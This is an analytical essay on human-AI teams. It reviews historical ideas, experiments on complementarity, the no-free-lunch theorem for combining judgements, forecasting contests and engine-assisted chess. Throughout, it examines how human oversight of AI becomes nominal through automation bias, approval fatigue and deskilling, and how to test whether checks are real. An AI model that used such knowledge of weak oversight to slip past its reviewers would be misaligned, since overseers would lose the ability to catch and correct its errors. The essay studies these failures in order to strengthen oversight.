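# Human-AI teams: whether they outperform their parts and whether the people in them provide real oversight

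## What human-AI teams are and why people expect them to be powerful and safe

A human-AI team is a person or an organisation and one or more AI systems that jointly produce a decision or a piece of work. Some writers call it a centaur or a hybrid. The idea predates machines able to fill the role. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect designing a hillside building with a computer as "clerk". The architect enters the excavation, floor slab and walls, and the computer redraws the scene on a display as the work goes on. Both contribute to the design. When the architect thinks to check whether glare from the windows could blind a driver, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

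Human-AI teams now take three common forms. A person may take advice from an AI and then decide, as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis. A person may supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or running programs, and occasionally stop for approval. Or an organisation may put AI at the centre of its work, while people set the aims, divide up the tasks and review the results.

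Papers on oversight define the person's role in different ways. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews performance in bulk. Approving every decision gives the tightest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Bulk review can handle the volume but detects harm to individuals late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses Baum and Laux's stricter definitions, in which the person in the loop is a part the process cannot run without, while the person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct its output. Under these definitions, only the person on the loop provides oversight. This helps avoid the common mistake of treating a required signature as evidence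 of oversight, when the person signing may be unable to spot or correct an error.

People make two claims about human-AI teams. The capability claim is that they are a distinct route to transformative capability, meaning ability great enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The alignment claim is that the people in them keep the team aligned, so that its actions match what the people it serves or affects want and value. The claims need separate treatment because a very capable team could still be badly supervised, and a well-supervised team might do no better than the AI alone.

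### The capability claim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) based his case for pairing people with computers on a record of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he noted what he did during the hours he counted as thinking, and found that about 85 per cent of that time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion, he needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, and then a few seconds to read off the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but he drew a division of labour from it. People would set goals, frame hypotheses, judge results and deal with the very rare situations that no program covers, while machines would do the searching, plotting and calculating in between.

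Licklider expected a person and a computer together to do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone, which is called augmentation. Complementarity means that the team also outperforms the AI working alone, and measuring it takes controlled experiments. Licklider had little reason to distinguish the two, because the computers of 1960 could do little of this work by themselves.

Engelbart added a mechanism for growth. He treated a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as a single system, and argued that improving any one of these would lead to improvements in the others. He proposed pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programming, so that better programmers would build better aids, which would make better programmers. Many later accounts of AI improving itself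 describe the same loop, except that in Engelbart's version people make the improvements.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) extended the idea to superhuman intelligence. He described "intelligence amplification" as an alternative to pure AI, in which networks and interfaces make people, or people and machines together, more intelligent than any human. He thought this was very likely easier, because the human brain already solves the hardest development problems and building on a working mind should be simpler than first finding out what a mind is. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to see what they could do together.

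Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers networks and organisations, as well as individual people, as possible sources of greater intelligence. He defines collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, such a system improves through better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information. Groups of people already make such gains without AI. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* that teaching a task is often easier than working it out afresh, that specialists together make things no one person could, and that members of a group catch one another's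 bad suggestions. It adds that output often fails to grow in proportion to the number of people. The economist Glen Weyl went further than Bostrom in a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), arguing that superintelligence in this collective sense has existed for thousands of years, and that separating AI from people makes it both dangerous and unproductive.

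None of this shows that teams are a separate route rather than a stage that AI passes through on its way to working alone, and two of the founding texts partly support the second view. Licklider called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. He predicted a "fairly long interim" before then, in which symbiosis would be used for 15 years, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. According to the summary in *SRG 4*, most of Bostrom's paths probably also end in machine superintelligence. In the discussion below that guide, one commenter argued that a team of humans with better and better weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

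Human-AI teams are a separate route to greater capability only if two conditions hold. First, people must still add something as the AI improves, so that removing them makes the results worse even with the newest system. Second, some of the progress must come from better ways of dividing and combining the work, and effort spent on these must improve results at least as much as effort spent making the AI more autonomous. If people add less with each new model, the team is a temporary stage, though it may last a long time. If people stay only because a law or a customer requires them, their presence is not evidence either way about whether they make the team more capable.

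Weston and Foerster (2025) give the most explicit recent defence of an alternative to self-improving AI in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. In self-improvement, a system updates itself without humans. In their "co-improvement", AI agents do research with humans, and each raises the other's ability and understanding. They expect this to find important paradigm shifts faster and to make the process more transparent and easier to steer. Part of their evidence is that past advances in AI took human researchers much effort and many dead ends. That history is equally consistent with a future in which machines explore the dead ends more efficiently than people do.

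*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise argues that co-improvement "looks like the fastest and safest way towards superintelligence". In its experiment, agents trained on multi-turn tasks with simulated users, modelled on real interaction histories, did better than baselines on algorithmic and software engineering tasks. This shows that training can make agents better partners, but leaves open whether people and AI working together would progress faster than AI working alone. Practitioners seem to expect close human involvement to be temporary. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as the present default, and many foresaw a move to the looser position on the loop. One participant from the energy industry spoke of building confidence in a system until "we can incrementally release the human".

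### The alignment claim

Greater power would not by itself make a team safe. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a clearly safer approach than pure AI, but he gave up that hope in the same essay. He wrote that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign because millions of years of evolution make humans see competition in a deadly light. Bostrom wrote, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, that nothing in his definition of collective superintelligence implies that a more intelligent society is better off or even wiser.

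Those who trust the person in the team to keep it safe must therefore be relying on something more specific than human involvement. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The person has acceptable aims.
2. The person can tell when the work departs from those aims.
3. The person can change the result.

From these it should follow that what the team does stays within acceptable aims.

The argument needs each premise. If the supervisor's aims are unacceptable, good supervision makes matters worse, since a bigot who oversees a university's admissions software can override it to push down the applicants it ranks highly. A well-meaning supervisor who cannot tell when a report hides a failure will approve the report. A supervisor who sees the failure coming but has no means to stop it can only watch. In any of these cases the team may still behave well because the AI happens to do the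 right thing, but then the AI's good behaviour rather than the person's supervision keeps the team aligned.

The second and third premises can also be met only partly, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose a supervisor notices 80 per cent of an AI's errors, tries to act on 90 per cent of those, and succeeds in 90 per cent of the attempts. The correction rate, or the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects, is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. A supervisor who notices only one error in ten can correct at most one in ten, however well the stop button works. None of the three premises covers the middle factor, which is how often the person tries to act on an error they have noticed. The premises concern only what the person can do, but the conclusion depends on the person doing it repeatedly, even when the work is dull.

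### Automation bias, under-reliance and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough independent checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts a program's mistaken diagnosis even though the scan contradicts it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because there is no wrong advice for the person to notice and reject.

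Carelessness only partly explains the bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is especially likely with reliable, high-performing systems, because it is then rational to focus on other things. For example, if an AI errs once in a thousand cases and a proper check takes five minutes, the checker works more than eighty hours for each error found. Most employers won't pay for that much checking, and few people could stay alert while doing it.

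Under-reliance is the opposite fault, in which people give a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override correct outputs. Telling people to be more sceptical may therefore just replace over-reliance with under-reliance. It helps if people can tell good advice from bad, and some working arrangements seem to support this. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they settle on an answer partly counters the influence of the machine's suggestion, though people like such systems less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking people for written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

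*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the checker's job gets harder as the machine gets better. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, where automatic control handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Licklider had noticed the same pattern in 1960 in large control systems whose operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and he did not call those systems symbiotic.

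Bainbridge then described what happens when the operator has to take over. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again. Yet the operator must step in when the process is already behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to get a feel for the current state of a plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to do this, but someone who must act quickly can't. Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. If a supervisor makes them keep a log, they can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

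A more serious irony is that a plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, but then has the operator check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, because nobody can then verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

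Part of this argument depends on speed, so it applies less to AI work that people can review slowly. Someone reviewing a finished contract or a mathematical proof can take a week, while a plant operator cannot. But it is still hard to check the work of a system that performs better than the reviewer, unless the reviewer has a test that doesn't rely on personal judgement. Bainbridge's remedies also have drawbacks. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also argued that if operators must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, and work at a rate, that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. This makes it harder for a team to be both powerful and safe, because slowing the AI down so that people can check it gives up some of the capability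 the team was supposed to have.

Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of monitors relied on skills gained in manual work, which later generations would not have. Losing an ability through reliance on a machine is called deskilling. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is both worker and supervisor, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to slow it down. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions in a row. Experienced developers come to trust that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

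This is a position paper with uneven evidence, some from older kinds of automation and some from users' accounts of their own inattention. It also concerns a different problem from the one in Bainbridge's control room, since attention fails with agents because too much happens, rather than because almost nothing does.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

If a person's presence guarantees so little, it helps to know what would be enough. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met:

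- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, authority to disregard the ranking might do.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
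- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Someone badly short of sleep lacks this, and so does someone whose mind wanders because watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the interests of users and others.

Fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power correspond closely to the three premises of the alignment claim. Self-control covers much of what those premises left out, which is whether a person who can intervene actually does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists overlapping conditions (evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome) and treats approval as largely a formality where these are missing. Listing time separately is useful because time pressure can remove both epistemic access and causal power.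 The conditions can also fail because of how an employer sets up the job. A manager who must fill posts with the best candidates and also police the hiring software for unfairness has conflicting roles, and a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output through to avoid justifying the change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly treats stimulating work, autonomy and a sense that one's contribution matters as parts of the safeguard.

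The definition leaves open how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because a robot arm and an admissions office need different things, but it lets an organisation call almost any arrangement effective. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so it is doubtful whether a person who lacks them should be blamed when things go wrong. People seem to notice when they lack these conditions. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

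An approval step that almost never changes the outcome when it should is a nominal check rather than a real one. Suppose an agent clearing old log files from a company's server asks an employee to approve the plan "delete logs older than 90 days". The plan is sound, and the employee, who is free to refuse, approves it. The agent then runs a command that points at the wrong folder and deletes customer records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the low-level details. If the agent had asked only after the deletion, it would merely have been notifying the employee. The check would be real if the screen showed the folder's name, the number of files and a few examples, and nothing happened until the employee answered. The employee could then see the mistake and prevent it.

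The company cannot tell these arrangements apart by counting refusals. An employee who approves all of a thousand requests may have stopped reading, or may be supervising an agent that made no mistakes. A better test is to slip in harmless requests that the company knows to be wrong and count how many the employee stops. There have to be few of them, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate to keep them alert.

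## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two combined

To test for complementarity, an experiment has to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many experiments don't measure the AI alone, so they can show only augmentation. In experiments that measured all three, simple arithmetic explains much of the results.

### When a person improves on the AI

Suppose an AI answers first and a person then accepts or changes its answer. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the correction rate, and *w* the spoiling rate, which is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person turns into errors. The person gains (1 − *a*)*c* by fixing errors and loses *aw* by breaking correct answers, so:

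team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

The person therefore helps only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each error. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time gives four correct answers per error, so the person must be more than four times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a correct answer. At 95 per cent accuracy the ratio must exceed 19, and at 99 per cent it must exceed 99.

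Take a person who corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its correct answers, a ratio of 8:

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 89% | 44 | 44.5 | about 89% |
| 95% | 20 | 47.5 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 4 | 49.5 | 94.45% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. When the AI's accuracy is above the break-even point of about 89 per cent, the team does worse than the AI alone, because the person has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. In practice, the rates at which people fix errors and spoil correct answers also change. Someone who comes to trust a reliable system will probably do less of both, and someone who accepts every answer does neither. The team then scores exactly what the AI scores, so a team can do well even when the person's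 check is only nominal.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 AI-made changes to a company's software, 10 of them faulty. At the rates above, the programmer stops 4 of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects about 50 of the 990 good ones. If each wrongly rejected change takes an hour to redo, the review is worthwhile only if each fault it stops would have done more harm than losing about 12 hours of work (49.5 divided by 4), not counting the time the programmer spends reviewing. Shutting down the payment system for a week would do far more harm than that, but a misspelt label would do less.

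An anonymous referee of a paper on human-AI teams argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare cases, which average performance doesn't capture. The referee wrote that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent can cripple a software system. A fall in accuracy from 99 to 94 per cent therefore doesn't prove that oversight is useless.

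The argument shows only that oversight could be worthwhile. We still need evidence that people catch the most serious errors, which may be harder to spot than the average one. Laboratory experiments are badly suited to providing this evidence. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a test with 500 cases contains about five errors, so one extra catch raises the measured correction rate by 20 percentage points. People can also cause serious harm by overruling the AI when it is right, for example when an operator overrides a correct emergency shutdown.

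Complementarity is similarly limited as a standard of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team can meet it with a negligible gain that took hours of monitoring. An unskilled person and a poor AI can also meet it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. And overall accuracy can improve while errors rise for one group of the people affected.

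### The 2024 meta-analysis

The paper that the referee criticised covered 25 studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is its much larger final version. The researchers looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the combination. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes between them. The researchers put different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

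On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Giving the task to whichever of the two was better at it would therefore typically have produced a better result than combining them.

The average masks two opposite results. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review found both outcomes using the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate each time. People alone scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews and the team scored 69 per cent, which was below the AI. People alone scored 81 per cent at classifying pictures of birds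 and the team scored 90 per cent, which was above both.

The formula shows how differently people treated the AI's answers in the two tasks. They must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors to raise accuracy from 73 per cent to 90 in the first task, and spoiled at least 5 per cent of its correct answers to lower accuracy from 73 per cent to 69 in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, tasks will tend to move from the first group to the second as AI improves, as happened in chess. The meta-analysis cannot confirm this, since it compares different tasks rather than following one task over time.

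There was also a statistically significant difference between decision and creative tasks. Combinations lost accuracy when participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). When participants created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval included zero. The researchers explain the difference by noting that creative work has separable parts, so a person can supply the idea and the AI the routine detail. In most decision tasks, both did the whole job and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

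These results mostly apply to one arrangement, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI. The review also excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where a team might be most valuable. Its benchmark is demanding because the researchers identified the better party after seeing the scores, whereas an employer often has to guess. In a small experiment, luck also inflates the score of whichever party came out ahead. Finally, participants are not held responsible for errors such as mislabelling a bird, so these experiments reveal little about how people behave when they are.

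### What later experiments add

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out some sign of improvement within the review's own data, where the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall gain or loss. Newer evidence has not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments).

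The second result comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first. The automated pipeline may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only small samples of its work by hand. It accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so the evidence lags behind the newest models. Still, a set of studies with little overlap, on a different kind of AI, produced the same pattern, so the 2024 result is unlikely to be a quirk of older software. Teams did better where people and AI divided the work. This supports the earlier suggestion about sub-tasks, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

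Many experiments may also give people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the first review and found that most did not tell participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave participants both this feedback and explanations from the AI tended to show complementarity, while studies that gave explanations without feedback tended to show the reverse. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive, and only feedback shows people which explanations to distrust.

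Conversation with the AI may also help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and people with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that scored 39 per cent alone. They improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

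The researchers then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. Those teams also did better on average than either the person or the AI alone. But on every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, so they would shrink or vanish on questions where it was right less often. People in the newer experiment may have got past the AI's errors because they could question it, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

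Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. At least 38 per cent of the variation in skill at working with AI could not be predicted from skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. An organisation's best specialist may therefore not be the best person to supervise an AI. The study's main limitation is the age of its models. When an AI is 71 per cent accurate, a person can improve on its answers by being only about two and a half times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a correct answer. Newer systems are more accurate on questions of this kind, so that ratio would have to be much higher.

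The clearest recent case of complementarity in a management task comes from Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a classroom game, 69 participants managed the stock of three products, one after another. They decided how much to order in each period without knowing future demand, and sometimes without knowing whether an earlier order would ever arrive. Each participant tried three arrangements, and the researchers converted profits to a common scale:

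- People who saw the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula, and then decided, scored 0.466.
- People who also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning, and then decided, scored 0.534.
- A language model that placed the orders itself, with optional guidance from the person every four periods, scored 0.464.

The language model scored 0.482 when it used the formula without human input. Averaged over the three products, the people who decided with the model's advice scored 0.534, about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two benchmarks, at 0.484. Occasional guidance, the looser kind of supervision that many practitioners expect to adopt, brought no such gain. Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could change this result.

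A group can show an average gain of this kind even if no member beats both the AI's score and their own unaided score. Suppose an AI scores 70, half of a group score 60 alone and the other half score 80. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 75, which is higher than the AI's score and the group's unaided average, both 70.

To rule this out, the researchers compared distributions of scores. If 80 per cent of people would score below some level using the better of their own work and the AI's, but only 20 per cent of those working with the AI score below it, then at least 60 per cent must have gained from the collaboration. By this method, at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants gained from the collaboration, depending on the product.

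Participants seem to have helped most where the model misread the situation. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes followed the formula, while participants noticed the problem and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and to fashion seasons.

The result has two weaknesses. The people working "alone" already had a formula to advise them, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to existing software rather than to unaided judgement. The average individual gain was also clear for only one of the three products, and three products are weak evidence for a claim about inventory management in general.

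### Correlated errors and the no-free-lunch theorem

A second opinion is useful only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4 per cent of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe could be right 96 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 12 per cent of cases and the maximum falls to 88 per cent. If they always err together, the maximum is 80 per cent, the same as for either alone. Correlated errors also limit oversight. At a correlation of 0.5, the person knows the right answer to only 40 per cent of the questions the AI gets wrong, so they can't correct more than 40 per cent of its errors unless the two reach an answer together that neither had alone.

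Combining people and machines can help because they tend to make different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected classifications of 4,800 images from people and image-recognition networks, and used a statistical model to combine them in pairs. The estimated correlation between judgements was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two machines. Mixed pairs therefore often beat pairs of the same kind. When the machine was much less accurate than the person, however, a second person could be the better partner.

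This study shows how much information a mixed pair holds, rather than how well people use it. A statistical model, trained on cases with known outcomes, combined the pair's answers. The mixed pair was compared with two people or two machines, not with its own better member. People without such a model miss much of the potential gain. In the one-way advice experiment that Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed, teams achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement available to someone who always chose correctly between the person and the AI.

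The two cannot reliably avoid this problem by stating how sure they are and following whoever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn each party's probability into a decision on a yes-or-no question. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a party gives 70 per cent, the answer is yes in 70 per cent. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worst* party, whatever the situation, and prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party can therefore all be less accurate than the worst party in some situations.

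A small example shows how this can happen. A loan officer and a program each estimate whether 35 applicants will repay:

| Applicants | Officer's estimate | Program's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | All repay |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | None repay |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | None repay |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Both repay |

The officer and the program are both perfectly calibrated. The officer gives 30 applicants a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and 27 of them repay. The officer gives the other 5 a 40 per cent chance, and 2 repay. The same holds for the program. Each alone judges 30 of the 35 applicants correctly. But if the bank follows whichever is more confident, it approves all six applicants on whom they disagree and judges only 27 of the 35 correctly. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. Each one's confidence reflects how often it is right overall, not how often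 it is right when the other disagrees.

The theorem shows that a team needs information beyond confidence to guarantee success. It does not show that teams must fail, or even that they usually do. If the bank kept records, it would see that applicants never repay when the officer and the program disagree about them. By rejecting all of these applicants, it would get 33 of 35 right, better than either party alone. Peng and colleagues identify this kind of learning as one way to overcome the limit, and it fits the finding that feedback helps. Another is for the person and the AI to make independent errors, but a team cannot assume this when both have learned from similar material.

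The theorem also allows one exception, which is that the team can safely follow a calibrated party that is completely certain. This supports letting the AI normally decide and having a person step in only for obvious mistakes. That arrangement keeps the spoiling rate near zero but offers no protection against errors that are not obvious.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, ask when a team does succeed. They assume that decisions are yes-or-no, that the person and the AI are both better than chance, and that their errors are independent given the true answer. If the team also keeps any answer on which both agree, their definitions imply that it beats the AI only if the person overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly, and beats the person only if it adopts the AI's answer over the person's rightly more often than wrongly.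 In seven clinical case studies they found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI can make people less willing to correct it. The correction rate would then fall as the AI's accuracy rises, and the person's contribution would shrink even faster than in the table of team accuracy above, unless the spoiling rate fell too.

Some theoretical results sound more pessimistic because they use a stricter benchmark. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that always picks one of its members' answers can never achieve complementarity. In that proof, the team must beat whichever member was closer to the truth on each case, and a team that only picks between their answers can at best match that member. The bird-classification team scored 90 per cent against its members' 81 and 73, but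 it would fail this test if it only chose between their two answers.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good place to look for complementarity, because people and AI have become almost equally good at it and events eventually show who was right. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals competed against a team of the ten best bots in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and far too little to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). People still took the top four places in the individual ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute used a separate benchmark to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, and concluded in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters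 on ForecastBench*.

When people and bots are equally accurate, a mixed team can still do better if they misjudge different events. Adding more forecasters is not enough. In the Metaculus contest, the team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a far wider gap than for the team of the ten best bots. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), differences in forecasters' errors matter as well as skill, so a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates the rest.

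Few studies have measured how mixed teams perform, and most of them involve less expert people or older AI. The same survey describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. This is evidence of augmentation only. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams without AI and 14 with it. The qualities of the people predicted how well the mixed teams did, but the benchmark scores of their AI models did not. With so few teams, spread over four models, a real difference between models would have been hard to detect.

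A more direct test of complementarity used prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and AI agents traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarize the paper in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* and report that the mixed markets did as well as or better than markets of AI agents alone. The experiment, run in April 2023 with 97 researchers, covered only 30 findings, five in each of six fields. Only three fields had a market for people alone, so the experiment could not test in the other three whether the mixed market beat both people alone and AI alone.

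In business forecasting, the value of human involvement seems to depend on the setting and the aim. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* also reviews a large field experiment in retail, in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short. In a study of a bakery, the most accurate sales forecast did not necessarily lead to the best business result, so human judgement still had a role even where people could not improve the forecast. None of these studies compares professionals working with the best 2026 bots to either working alone, so it is still unknown whether expert forecasters make the strongest systems more accurate.

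## Chess players working with engines

Chess programs, which players call engines, passed the best human players about twenty years ago, whereas AI has only recently caught up with the best human forecasters. Chess therefore offers a longer record of how human-AI teams perform as the AI improves. For some years, people working with engines seem to have played better than either could alone. That advantage has since shrunk almost to nothing, although nobody measured the decline well.

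### Kasparov's match in León and the amateurs of 2005

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player used a PC running an engine of his choice. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but the match with them ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed this to the engines, which kept both players from making tactical blunders and so cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to prove that explanation. No engine played alone, so we also can't tell from the match whether either player with his engine was stronger than the engine by itself.

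A better test came in 2005, when the chess server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament. Entrants could use any help, including several computers or a team of grandmasters, and some let an engine play on its own. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), two Hydra supercomputers, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. One engine without human help got further, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* describes it as "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a weaker machine.

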